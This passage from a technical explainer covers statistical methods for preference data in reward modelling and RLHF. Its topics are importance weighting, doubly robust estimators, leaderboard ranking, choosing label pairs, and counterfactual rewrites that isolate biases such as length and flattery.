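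Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda score limits their influence, since nobody can prefer a response more than 100% of the time. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the score favours broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones, which critics consider a bias towards blandness. Annotators can also have an incentive to misreport their preferences under Borda voting.

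Another option, which the same survey reports is common, is to replace the labels for each pair with the majority's choice. The fitted reward then ranks responses by how many rivals they beat, which is Copeland's voting rule. In the first example, majority labels put y2 first under every sampler. But they treat a 50.2% majority the same as a unanimous one, and distinguishing 50.2% from 50% would take more than 50,000 labels on that pair.

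A Borda score seems a legitimate target when the developer has chosen the rivals for a reason and says what they are. "People prefer this reply to our current model's replies 55% of the time" is a clear claim that anyone with access to both models can check, though it doesn't mean that the reply gives people the most benefit. Shirali and colleagues' objection is much stronger against the usual practice, in which the rivals are whatever the sampler produced and developers treat the resulting reward as a general measure of quality.

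The two targets often agree. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that they give the same ranking if individual deviations from the average reward are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, under a mild condition on that distribution. These assumptions may roughly hold for two explanations of photosynthesis, but they are unlikely to hold when one response takes a side in a political argument and the other avoids it, since people's opinions of the first will vary much more.

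## Reweighting the data to a different pair distribution

A developer who wants to compare a model's outputs with one set of alternatives may already have thousands of comparisons with a different set. Because new labels are expensive, the developer may want to reuse the existing ones. Importance weighting counts some records more heavily than others, so that the weighted dataset resembles one drawn from the desired pair distribution.

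Reweighting changes how much each pair counts but doesn't change any pair effect. It is therefore useful for quantities that depend on the mix of pairs, such as a Borda score, a policy's value or the rewards learned by a model that can't fit the data.

### Naming the target

An importance weight is a ratio:

w(x, y, y') = probability of the prompt and pair under the target / probability under the scheme that produced the data

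The developer has to choose the target distribution of pairs, which gives the numerator of each weight. For estimating how often people would prefer a policy's responses, the target pairs those responses with responses from a chosen anchor, on the prompts that future users will write. For training a reward model for reinforcement learning, the target is the distribution of response pairs that the policy will produce during training. For a leaderboard, the target might pair every model equally often with every other on the same prompts.

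No target distribution is neutral. A uniform distribution over all possible texts would consist almost entirely of gibberish, and a uniform distribution over the texts in a dataset still depends on which paraphrases the sampling scheme collected. Two analysts can correctly reweight the same votes to different targets and get different rankings.

Once the target is fixed, the method rests on one line of algebra. Write p for the pair effect, μ for the data's distribution and μ* for the target. Then

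Σ μ* · p = Σ μ · (μ*/μ) · p

where both sums run over prompts and pairs. The left side is the win rate the developer wants. The right side is an average over the data's own distribution, so multiplying each recorded label by μ*/μ and averaging gives an estimate of it.

### A worked example

Suppose a response beats weak rivals 80% of the time and strong rivals 40% of the time. If 90% of the comparisons in the log are against weak rivals, its raw win rate is

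0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 76%

It would win 60% of comparisons against an even mix of weak and strong rivals. To recover that figure from the log, the analyst weights each comparison with a weak rival by 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each comparison with a strong rival by 0.5/0.1 = 5. In a log of 1,000 comparisons, the 720 wins over weak rivals then count as 400 and the 40 wins over strong rivals count as 200, for a total of 600 out of 1,000.

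The cost is precision. Half of the answer now depends on only 100 records. A standard measure of this loss, the effective sample size, divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights:

1,000² / (900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360

The 1,000 comparisons are worth about as much as 360 drawn from the even mix. If only 1% of the rivals in the log had been strong, each would have a weight of 50, and the 1,000 comparisons would be worth about 40.

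Analysts often cap large weights to limit this loss, but a cap replaces the chosen target with one closer to the data. In the example, capping the weights at 2 raises the effective sample size to about 720 and changes the estimated win rate to 69%, which is correct for a mix with 71% weak rivals, not for the chosen target.

The same weights can be used in a reward model's loss. In the Great Fire example, suppose 80% of the data compared the long correct answer with the short correct one, for which the true figure is 70%. Weighting the three pairs equally would move the model's prediction for that comparison from 72% to 80%. The prediction becomes less accurate because equal weighting gives that pair less influence on the loss.

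### Adding a model of the outcomes

Another way to get from the log to the even mix is to train a model that predicts the label for any pair, then average its predictions over that mix. Statisticians call this the direct method. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes its weaknesses as complementary to those of importance weighting, since the direct method is biased if the model is wrong, while importance weighting is noisy if the weights are large.

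A doubly robust estimator combines them. Write ĝ for the outcome model's predicted chance that the first response wins.

1. Average ĝ over pairs drawn from the target.
2. For every recorded comparison, subtract the prediction from the label, giving L − ĝ.
3. Multiply these errors by the importance weights, average them and add the result to the first average.

Suppose the outcome model correctly predicts a win rate of 80% against weak rivals but predicts 60% against strong ones, where the true rate is 40%. Its average over the even mix is 70%, which is 10 points too high. In the log, observed outcomes minus predictions average zero against weak rivals and −0.20 against strong ones. Strong rivals make up 10% of the log and get a weight of 5, so the correction is 0.1 × 5 × (−0.20) = −0.10, which brings the estimate down to 60%.

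Suppose the outcome model is right but the analyst wrongly believes that 80% of the rivals in the log were weak, and uses weights of 0.625 and 2.5. The model's errors average zero against both kinds of rival, so the correction is zero whatever the weights are. The estimate fails only when both the outcome model and the weights are wrong.

| | Correct weights | Wrong weights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outcome model | 60% | 60% |
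| Wrong outcome model | 60% | 65% |

Even the worst case is better than the direct method's 70%. The wrong weights give comparisons with strong rivals half the influence they should have, so the correction removes half of the model's 10-point error. In general, the remaining bias behaves like the product of the errors in the weights and the model, which is small when both are roughly right.

The outcome model can also reduce the noise, since the weights multiply prediction errors instead of whole labels. The gain may be modest with yes-or-no labels, because even a perfect model can't predict which output an annotator will choose in a close comparison.

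### An early version for single texts

Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, applied both estimators to language models, using data in which each reader sees one text and gives a numerical response Y. They define the value of a model f as the average response if a random person read a random text from f. If P_f is the probability of a text under the model and P_R its probability in the experiment, then

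V(f) = average of ( P_f(X) / P_R(X) ) · Y

over the experiment's records. The doubly robust version is

V(f) = average of ( P_f(X) / P_R(X) ) · ( Y − ĝ(X) ) + average of ĝ over texts written by f

where ĝ now predicts the reader's response to a text. Lin and colleagues trained language models to maximise each estimate. They prove that the second is unbiased if either P_R or ĝ is correct. When researchers assign texts to readers at random they know P_R, so a bad outcome model can't bias the result.

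One experiment used crowdworkers' judgements of whether online comments were hate speech. In another, readers saw short texts about the Hong Kong protests, assembled from random passages, and rated from 0 to 100 how far the United States should support Hong Kong. With GPT-4 as judge, the doubly robust method beat training on the outcome model alone for hate speech. For the Hong Kong texts, plain weighting did best. Lin and colleagues suggest that the outcome model there, a simple regression that predicted the ratings poorly, added noise.

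Lin and colleagues then trained the outcome model on Hong Kong ratings with the sign reversed, so that it favoured the wrong texts. The method that relied on this model alone became significantly worse, while the doubly robust method improved somewhat. They do not explain this improvement.

The experiments don't fully match the theory. If the researchers draw texts uniformly from a fixed collection, P_R is known, but it is zero for every text outside the collection, and a language model often writes new texts. Lin and colleagues estimated P_R with a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on the collection, which treats the collection as a sample from a broader distribution. This is reasonable, but the weights are then only estimates. The judging was also noisy. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, human annotators scored 0.17 with one another and 0.22 with GPT-4.

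### Doubly robust estimates from pairs

Lin and colleagues left paired data for later work. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) provide a version for pairs of responses drawn independently from one reference policy, π_ref. They estimate the "total preference" for a new policy π, which is its win rate with π_ref as the anchor, or the probability that people prefer a response from π to one from π_ref.

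Because the rivals already come from the right distribution, only one response in each pair needs a weight:

w(y) = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

Each record serves twice, once with y in the role of the new policy's response and once with y'. The weighted estimate is the average of

½ · [ w(y) · L + w(y') · (1 − L) ]

and the doubly robust estimate is the average of

½ · [ ĝ(π, y) + ĝ(π, y') ] + ½ · [ w(y) − w(y') ] · [ L − ĝ(y, y') ]

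Here ĝ(y, y') is the predicted chance that y beats y', and ĝ(π, y) is the average predicted chance that a fresh response from π beats y. Suppose the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to write y and half as likely to write y'. The outcome model predicted a 60% chance that y would win, but the annotator chose y'. The correction is ½ × 1.5 × (−0.6) = −0.45, so this record counts against the new policy.

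Xu and colleagues prove that the bias is at most proportional to the error in π_ref multiplied by the error in ĝ. Halving both errors would cut this bound to a quarter. They assume that the ratio π/π_ref stays below a fixed limit.

Xu and colleagues tested the theory in a case where they knew the right answer. They had a fine-tuned model write film reviews, labelled pairs of reviews with a sentiment classifier, and trained a second model on these labels with DPO. The second model's true total preference over the first was 0.681. They then estimated this number using correct and incorrect versions of the outcome model and the reference policy, repeating the exercise 500 times. The incorrect outcome model returned random numbers between 0 and 1, and the incorrect reference policy was the model before fine-tuning. The error became small at moderate sample sizes when either component was correct,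 but when both were incorrect it was much larger and barely improved after 800 pairs.

Random predictions are an easy test case for an inaccurate outcome model because they are not biased towards any kind of response. An outcome model that overrates long answers would be a more realistic test.

Xu and colleagues also train policies to maximise the doubly robust estimate, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy. On a summarisation task with GPT-4o as judge, the resulting policy won between 57.5% and 98.5% of comparisons against seven variants of DPO. On HH-RLHF, the version with a Bradley-Terry outcome model won 57% of comparisons with ordinary reinforcement learning and roughly matched DPO, and a version with a more flexible outcome model did better. These comparisons test the whole training method, including fresh samples from the policy during training, which DPO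 doesn't use. Xu and colleagues also cap the weights to keep training stable, so the policy doesn't maximise exactly the quantity in the theorem.

### Following the policy as it changes

As reinforcement learning moves the policy away from the responses in the reward model's training data, the reward model's scores can keep rising while people judge the responses to be worse. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attribute this to fitting a misspecified reward model to the wrong pair distribution. The rewards that best fit pairs from the starting policy generally differ from those that best fit pairs from the current policy, even with unlimited labels.

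Their target is a pair of responses that both come from the current policy, π_now. If π_start wrote the original pairs, the weight is the product of two ratios:

w = [ π_now(y | x) / π_start(y | x) ] · [ π_now(y' | x) / π_start(y' | x) ]

The annotators' preference probability appears in both the target and data distributions, so it cancels out of the weights. Retraining the reward model after every policy update would be too slow. Ackermann and colleagues instead train the policy on 100,000 samples, reweight the original pairs, retrain the reward model without collecting new labels, and continue.

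They first tried the method on a toy problem in which a "response" is a point in a square and the reward model is a tiny network that cannot fit the true reward everywhere. With raw weights, three rounds brought the policy close to the optimum, while ordinary training stalled. They then trained language models, using a larger reward model instead of people as both annotator and judge. The table shows how often the trained model's responses beat the reference responses in each dataset.

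| Model and task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains on summaries are large, but the weights may not account for much of them. In the language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. Even if the current policy is 10⁴³ times less likely than the starting policy to write a pair, that pair keeps about 91% of its original influence. A reward model trained with these weights therefore fits a distribution much closer to the old one than to the new one.

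The method also changes the penalty so that each round keeps the policy close to the previous round's policy instead of the starting one. In a separate run with Pythia 1B, ordinary training won 59.6% of comparisons. Changing only the penalty raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. The remaining gain of about one to four points could come from the reweighted reward model, but each version was run only once, and results for Pythia 1B varied by two or three points between runs.

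Ackermann and colleagues also examine an earlier method, weighted preference optimization, which multiplies each pair's DPO loss by the probability of both responses under the current policy. It doesn't divide by their probability under the starting policy, so it matches the intended distribution only if the starting policy gave every response equal probability. The method still improved on DPO in some of their experiments, which is another sign that a weight can help training without matching any stated distribution.

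### Rankings of whole models

Weights are easier to calculate for leaderboards, because the operator chooses which models to match and can record the probability of each pairing. Frauen and colleagues build on this in DMLRank, their doubly robust method for ranking models from votes. An analyst first chooses a ranking score that depends only on the preference probabilities for each prompt. This can be a Borda score, the Bradley-Terry scores closest to the true log-odds, or rank centrality. Rank centrality is the share of time a hypothetical user would spend with each model if they kept switching between models, moving towards the ones people prefer.

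For the Borda score, with ties and display order left aside, the method replaces the unknown probability that model j beats model k on prompt x with

μ̂_jk(x) + [ S_jk / s_jk(x) ] · [ L_jk − μ̂_jk(x) ]

The first term is a prediction, which can come from any machine-learning model. S_jk is 1 if the log contains a vote on that match and 0 if not, and s_jk(x) is the chance that it does. If two models have a 5% chance of a recorded vote on a given kind of prompt, the prediction error for each recorded vote is multiplied by 20. Averaging over opponents and prompts gives the score. For the other two scores, a further factor adjusts each correction for how strongly that match affects the score.

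DMLRank trains the prediction model on one part of the data and applies it to another, then swaps the parts. Without this step, called cross-fitting, the model could memorise the votes used to correct its predictions, which would mask its errors. The method still requires that every match have some chance of receiving a vote and that votes be missing at random.

The main benefit of the correction is more reliable confidence intervals. Frauen and colleagues calculated 95% intervals with and without it in simulations with 1,000 prompts. The corrected intervals contained the true Borda scores in 94% of runs, compared with 17% for intervals from the predictions alone. For Bradley-Terry scores, the figures were 90% and 9%. Tripling the number of prompts reduced the uncorrected method's average error, but its intervals still contained the true Borda scores in only 15% of runs.

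Frauen and colleagues also applied DMLRank to 32,980 prompts and 20 models from Chatbot Arena. The rankings were mostly similar to the published ranking, and the correction changed the scores only slightly. The uncorrected intervals shrank to almost zero width, which would make an operator far too confident about small differences between models. Since nobody knows the true ranking, this test can't show which scores were more accurate. They also derive a rule for choosing which matches to label next on a fixed budget.

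An alternative keeps the Bradley-Terry model but lets each language model's score vary with the prompt. *Fisher Random Walk* (Zhang, Belloni and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to compare two models that may never have been compared directly. If A was compared with B, and B with C, the prediction errors in those comparisons help correct the estimated gap between A and C. The method spreads the correction over all the chains of comparisons that connect the two models, relying more on comparisons that carry more information about the gap. It can also reweight prompts, for example when the votes concern sports in general but the developer's users mostly ask about one sport.

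Indirect evidence is useful when votes are scarce, but its accuracy depends on how well the Bradley-Terry assumption holds. In the Great Fire example, the two comparisons with the short answer led to a badly wrong prediction for how the two long answers would compare with each other, and a correction built from the same comparisons would not fix that error.

### Dropping the logistic curve

Since the pair distribution affects the rewards mainly when the model can't fit, a developer could try to improve the fit instead of weighting the data. One possible culprit is the logistic curve that turns reward gaps into probabilities. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, replaces it with an unknown increasing function Φ:

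P(y preferred to y') = Φ( r(x, y) − r(x, y') )

Kallus proposes three methods that compute reward gaps from the policy, as DPO does, but either learn Φ from the labels or do without it. The first finds the best-fitting increasing curve for each candidate policy. The second estimates the curve by smoothing the labels against the reward gaps, in a way that makes the policy insensitive to small errors in the curve. The third estimates no curve and only trains the policy to give larger gaps to records in which annotators chose the first response than to records in which they chose the second.

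In simulations with ten possible responses and 1,000 labelled pairs, Kallus gradually moved the true preference curve away from the logistic one. With the logistic curve, the better response had a 98% chance of being preferred when the reward gap was 1. With the curve furthest from logistic, that chance was only 56% at a gap of 1 and 94% at a gap of 2. DPO did well with the logistic curve and got worse as the true curve moved away from it. The smoothing method gave the best policies throughout.

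These methods still need suitable pairs in the data. Kallus requires that no pair be too rare compared with how often it would appear if both outputs were drawn independently from the reference policy. Data drawn that way satisfy the condition.

A flexible curve also can't fit every set of preferences. In the Great Fire example, annotators prefer the long wrong answer to the short correct one, so the long wrong answer must have the higher reward. The long correct answer's lead over the long wrong one must then be smaller than its lead over the short correct one. Since the long correct answer beats the short one 70% of the time, any increasing curve predicts that it beats the long wrong one less than 70% of the time, but it actually does so 90% of the time. As long as each response has a single reward, the fitted rewards will still depend on how often each pair appears.

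### Weights that remove a bias

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) weights training pairs for a different purpose, to make a reward model rely less on length and formatting. It starts from RM-Bench, a benchmark with correct and incorrect answers written in plainer and richer styles. The correct answer has the richer style on Easy questions, and the incorrect answer has it on Hard questions. A reward model that prefers the richer style therefore does well on Easy questions and badly on Hard ones.

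For each training pair, the researchers estimate a susceptibility, which is how the model's loss on each set of questions would respond if that pair counted slightly more. They do this by sampling many slightly altered versions of the trained network and measuring how the loss on the pair and the loss on the benchmark vary together. The weight of pair i is then

ρ_i = 1 + α · (χ⁺ d)_i

where d is the desired change in the benchmark losses, χ is the table of susceptibilities, χ⁺ is its pseudo-inverse and α sets the strength. The pseudo-inverse finds the smallest change in the weights that would produce the desired change, to a first approximation. Wang and colleagues asked for higher losses on Easy questions and lower ones on Hard questions, then retrained the model from scratch on the reweighted pairs.

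With a 9-billion-parameter model and 74,508 pairs, accuracy on Hard questions rose from 42.4% to 56.6%. Accuracy on Easy questions fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and the overall score barely changed. On a separate benchmark, accuracy fell by 1.4 points. The largest drop was on Easy questions about safe requests that a model should answer, from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced this drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal. The method had reduced the weight of these pairs because the longer response won.

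These weights do not correspond to any distribution of prompts and responses, because some are negative and an importance weight is a ratio of probabilities, which cannot be negative. Wang and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the pairs with negative weights, about 5.3% of the total. Swapping labels may produce a more useful reward model, but that model no longer estimates what any population of annotators prefers. A developer would judge these weights by how the trained model behaves, rather than by whether they reproduce the target distribution, which is the test for importance weights.

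### Where reweighting fails

For many datasets, nobody outside the developer can compute the denominator of the importance weights. Xu and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a model on the recorded responses and using its probabilities as a substitute. This is riskier for data such as HH-RLHF, where the models changed during collection. Both responses in a record may come from the same week's model, so multiplying even perfect probabilities for single responses would give the wrong probability for the pair. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) adds that poorly estimated weights can greatly increase the variance of the model an analyst trains with them.

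Coarser weights are often more practical. An analyst can match the target's mix of model pairs, or of long and short responses, without knowing the probability of any text. This corrects only the distribution of those features, so the records within each group still follow the old sampling scheme.

Reweighting works poorly for long texts even when both policies are known exactly. Suppose the old policy chooses each word independently from two equally likely options, and the new policy picks the first option 60% of the time. Each choice multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8. The average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.04 per choice, so after 100 choices it is about 50, and 1,000 weighted responses are about as informative as 20 unweighted ones. If both responses in a pair need a weight, as in Ackermann and colleagues' method, the average squared weight is about 2,550, and 1,000 weighted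 pairs are less informative than one unweighted pair. The loss is this large even though the two policies are quite similar and a 100-word answer is short.

This is why practical methods cap or flatten the weights, which keeps the resulting estimates close to the unweighted ones. A doubly robust estimator is less affected, but only because it relies more on the outcome model.

Reweighting doesn't work where overlap fails. If the log in the worked example contained no strong rivals, the weighted average would use only comparisons with weak rivals, whatever the weights. The outcome model would still make predictions for strong rivals, but there would be no labels to correct those predictions, so the estimate would be right only if the model happened to extrapolate well.

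Reweighting can correct for who judges if the log records the relevant trait. In the arena where doctors cast 80% of the votes on a drug question but make up 5% of users, weights of 0.0625 for doctors and 4.75 for everyone else bring the technical answer's share from 78% down to the correct 33%. The 1,000 weighted votes then give about as much precision as 220 equally weighted ones. If the log doesn't record who is a doctor, every vote on that pair gets the same weight and the share stays at 78%.

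The same is true when the people who prefer y are twice as likely to vote as those who prefer y'. The recorded 75% was 15 points above the true share, and no weight computed from the prompt and the two texts would change it. A doubly robust estimator has the same bias because its outcome model is fit to the same votes, so it also predicts 75% and there is no average error left to correct.

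## Choosing and editing pairs to isolate causes

A developer who is still collecting labels can prevent many of the failures that reweighting can't repair, because it is easy at that stage to add a missing comparison or record who is judging. Collecting preferences at that stage is an experiment, and the estimand determines which pairs annotators should see.

| Estimand | Pairs to show |
|---|---|
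| Pair effect | The same two texts, in random order, to many annotators |
| Borda score | The response against rivals drawn from a stated distribution |
| Feature effect | Two versions of a response that differ in one feature, or texts whose features vary independently |
| Policy value | Fresh responses from the policy against fresh responses from the anchor, on prompts like those of future users |

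A developer with several questions usually needs several kinds of pair.

### Random assignment and a reserved sample

If annotators are paid, the developer can assign prompts to them at random at almost no extra cost, which prevents confounding between the prompts and the annotators' tastes. The system should also save the probability with which it chose each pair, so that analysts can compute importance weights.

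Reserving a share of the labels for uniformly drawn pairs protects against a selection rule that ignores some comparisons. Suppose the system chooses 90% of its pairs by some rule and draws the other 10% uniformly from the candidates for each prompt. If the rule chooses a pair with probability a and a uniform draw chooses it with probability u, the pair's weight for estimating an average over uniform pairs is

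u / (0.9a + 0.1u)

A pair's weight can't exceed 10, even if the rule never chooses that pair. The effective sample size is therefore at least a tenth of the whole dataset, so weighting all the labels should be about as precise as using only the reserved ones, and often more precise. With 20,000 labels, the 2,000 reserved ones alone would give a win rate with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points.

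The reserved sample can be used to estimate Borda scores and policy values if the candidates include the responses of interest, but it doesn't isolate feature effects. If every candidate expresses similar values, responses drawn uniformly from them will too.

### Pairs that train a policy cheaply

Developers often mainly want a better policy from as few labels as possible. Feng and colleagues designed PILAF for this purpose. It corrects a mismatch between what DPO's loss responds to and what would improve the policy.

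Write Δ* for the true reward gap between two responses and Δ for the gap that the current policy implies. The best direction for improving the policy depends on the error Δ* − Δ, but the loss responds to σ(Δ*) − σ(Δ). If the policy already implies a large gap, the logistic curve is nearly flat there, and even a large error has little influence on training. For small errors,

σ(Δ*) − σ(Δ) ≈ σ'(Δ) · (Δ* − Δ)

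where σ' is the slope of the curve. Showing each pair in proportion to 1/σ'(Δ) would cancel the unwanted factor, and

1/σ'(Δ) = 2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ)

Ordinary sampling from the current policy π supplies the constant term. To supply the other two, PILAF draws one response from each of two altered policies:

π⁺ ∝ π · e^r and π⁻ ∝ π · e^(−r), with r = β · log( π / π_ref )

Here π_ref is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. π⁺ exaggerates what training has changed so far, and π⁻ partly reverses it. With β = 0.1, a response that training has made 1,000 times more likely is about twice as likely under π⁺ as under the current model, and about half as likely under π⁻. Compared with ordinary sampling, a pair with an implied gap of 2 is boosted about 2.4 times as much as a pair with no gap.

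For each prompt, the practical version draws both responses from π with probability 1/2, and otherwise draws one from π⁺ and one from π⁻. To sample from π⁺ or π⁻, it combines the two models' scores for each possible next token, using weights of 1 + β and −β for π⁺ and 1 − β and β for π⁻.

Feng and colleagues prove that under the exact scheme, the loss pushes the policy in the direction that most quickly improves the true objective, apart from a second-order error. They also prove that the estimates are most precise in the directions that matter most to that objective. Both results assume the Bradley-Terry model, and the second also assumes that the policy can represent the true rewards. "Optimal" in the paper's title refers to these properties, and the theorems don't compare the scheme with every alternative.

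In the main experiment, Feng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on HH-RLHF prompts, with a reward model instead of annotators. The table shows results after a second round of data collection. The last column is the mean reward minus 0.1 times the distance from the starting model.

| How the pairs were drawn | Mean reward | Distance from starting model | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two draws from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 |
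| Best against worst of eight, by the policy's own rewards | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 |
| Current policy against starting model, with a modified loss | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 |

PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards about halfway through training, which Feng and colleagues estimate saves roughly 40% of labels and computation. Generating a pair takes 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary sampling on average. The simulated annotator was built to follow the Bradley-Terry model, so we don't know how much of the saving would remain with people who disagree with one another.

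Pairs chosen this way are a poor basis for other conclusions. Users never receive responses from π⁺ or π⁻, so the raw win rate across all the pairs doesn't describe any population of responses of interest. On tails, the two responses also come from different distributions, so if annotators disagree, the fitted rewards need not follow the Borda scores against any distribution of rivals.

A developer can avoid some of this loss by recording the coin flips. The pairs sampled when the coin landed heads are independent draws from the current policy, so the developer can use them to estimate how a response fares against that policy's outputs. But if the policy changes after every batch, each version will have only a few such pairs.

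### A labelling budget for a stated target

Frauen and colleagues start from the estimand instead. Their DMLRank method for leaderboards includes a rule for buying labels, which minimises the total variance of the models' ranking scores for a given budget. The chance of buying a label for models j and k on prompt x is

s_jk(x) = √( V_jk(x) / ( λ · c_jk ) ), kept between α and 1

V measures how strongly noise in this label would affect the scores, and c is the label's price. The analyst adjusts λ until the expected cost matches the budget. The floor α preserves overlap.

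For Borda scores without ties, V is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that j wins. The square root of p(1 − p) is 0.5 for an even match and 0.3 for a match that one side wins 90% of the time. If labels cost the same, the rule therefore allocates five labels to the even match for every three to the lopsided one. Quadrupling the price of a label halves the chance of buying it.

Suppose a model wins 50% of the time against one rival and 90% against another, so its Borda score against an even mix of the two is 70%. If the data has five labels against the first rival for every three against the second, the model's raw win rate is 65%. Importance weights correct this to 70% by giving the two rivals equal total weight.

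The improvement is modest. In this example, perfect knowledge of both win rates would reduce the variance by about 6% compared with collecting equal numbers of labels. In simulations with 1,500 prompts and a budget of 2,000, Frauen and colleagues' rule reduced the average error by 8% for Borda scores, 4% for Bradley-Terry scores and 15% for rank centrality, but the confidence intervals overlapped in every case. The rule also needs estimates of p before the labels exist, either from earlier votes or from an AI judge. Because these estimates may be wrong, Frauen and colleagues suggest mixing the rule with some random labelling.

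### Editing one feature at a time

To separate the effects of features that tend to occur together, a developer can edit responses to change only one feature and ask annotators to choose between the two versions. Better sampling of natural responses doesn't separate these features. As in conjoint analysis, the measured effect of the feature applies to the collection of responses used.

In practice, a language model that is told to change one feature often changes others as well. Reber and colleagues address this in RATE by rewriting twice. If a response has the feature, the first rewrite removes it and the second puts it back. The estimated effect on a reward R is then

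R(second rewrite) − R(first rewrite)

This comparison excludes the original text. If the rewriter always fixes spelling mistakes, for example, it has fixed them in both versions, so the improvement cancels out.

Reber and colleagues tested double rewriting by estimating the effect of beginning a film review with a vowel, which should be zero. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. One such review, with typos in 30% of its words, scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Rewriting it again to begin with a vowel left the score at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that the opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. Across the dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more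 typos, but the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly negative.

The proof that RATE is unbiased assumes that the side effects of a rewrite follow the same distribution in both directions, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the feature's own. Rewrites that change length could easily violate the first assumption. Shortening the paragraph on the Great Fire may remove the mention of the bakery in Pudding Lane, and lengthening it again may add some other detail, possibly a false one.

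Reber and colleagues found that length affected several leading reward models much less than a plain comparison of long and short responses suggested. This result is only about reward models, so a developer who wants to learn what people prefer has to show them the two rewrites.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, using 100 doubly rewritten pairs for each feature and three human judgements per pair. Reward models contradicted the human majority on about 15% of the list pairs and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. AI judges chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. These estimates are rough, because with 100 pairs each human percentage has a standard error of up to 5 points. They also cover a narrow range of prompts, mostly short questions.

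The human judgements also show that not every supposed bias is a mistake. Reward models chose the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs. Their choices differed from the human majority's in only about 15% of these pairs, so the majority must have favoured the list in roughly three quarters or more.

### Edits that nobody judged

Human judgements of edited pairs are expensive, so many methods assign labels by a rule instead. An early example is *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), first released in 2024, which treats anything that affects a choice regardless of the prompt, such as length or bold type, as an artefact that a reward model should ignore.

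For each prompt, RRM borrows the responses from two other records and creates 14 new comparisons. In eight, one of the prompt's own responses is preferred to a borrowed one, and in six, two borrowed responses tie. A borrowed response may be long and attractively formatted, but it answers a different prompt, so the reward model can no longer rely on appearance.

Accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, but accuracy on its reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues also trained policies on each reward model's choices. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for response length, rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, and responses became 29% shorter. In another test, they added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred responses in the training data. When selecting among new responses, the augmented model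 chose those with this phrase less often than the ordinary model did.

These results show that the method weakens a reward model's reliance on appearance, but not whether people value appearance, because the method assumes that they don't, or at least that appearance shouldn't count.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, go further and reverse some of the recorded preferences. They began with about 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response, A, was longer than the other, B. GPT-4o mini rewrote the responses to change their length but not their meaning, and a reward model compared the rewrites with the originals. They classed a pair as length-biased if the model's choice flipped in more than half of these comparisons, as it did for 47% of pairs. They then added training pairs in which B beat a version of A cut to B's length, and pairs in which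 a response beat a version of the same length with worse content.

Kim and colleagues tested the resulting reward model on Chatbot Arena votes where people chose a clearly shorter response. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 49%. A policy trained with it won 37% of length-controlled comparisons with a Llama 2 chat model, up from 19%, and wrote responses about 45% shorter.

The reward-model result is less impressive than it looks. Guessing would also give about 50% on this test, and always choosing the shorter response would score 100%. On RewardBench, the reward model scored about 49% before training and 51% after, so it wasn't a good judge either time.

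The new labels also depend on the doubtful assumption that people would choose the same text as the reward model when both texts are the same length. A flip from A to B after A is shortened shows only that the model's choice depended on length, and nobody compared the shortened A with B.

A rule can rest on a weaker assumption. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) add a superficial feature to the rejected response and keep the original label. This requires only that the feature doesn't make the rejected response better than the preferred one, and they filter the edited pairs to check this. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also trains reward models on edited pairs, always labeling the version with the exaggerated feature as rejected. This reduced the models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. But for lists, this rule would contradict the preferences of most people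 in the same paper.

Labels assigned by a rule or a model may well improve a reward model, but they reflect the developer's view of what should count. Estimating how a feature affects human preferences requires edited pairs that people have judged.

### Asking annotators for their reasons

A developer can also ask annotators which feature decided their choice, instead of editing the responses. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) propose ReCouPLe, which trains a reward model on these reasons. So far they have tested it only on simulated robots.

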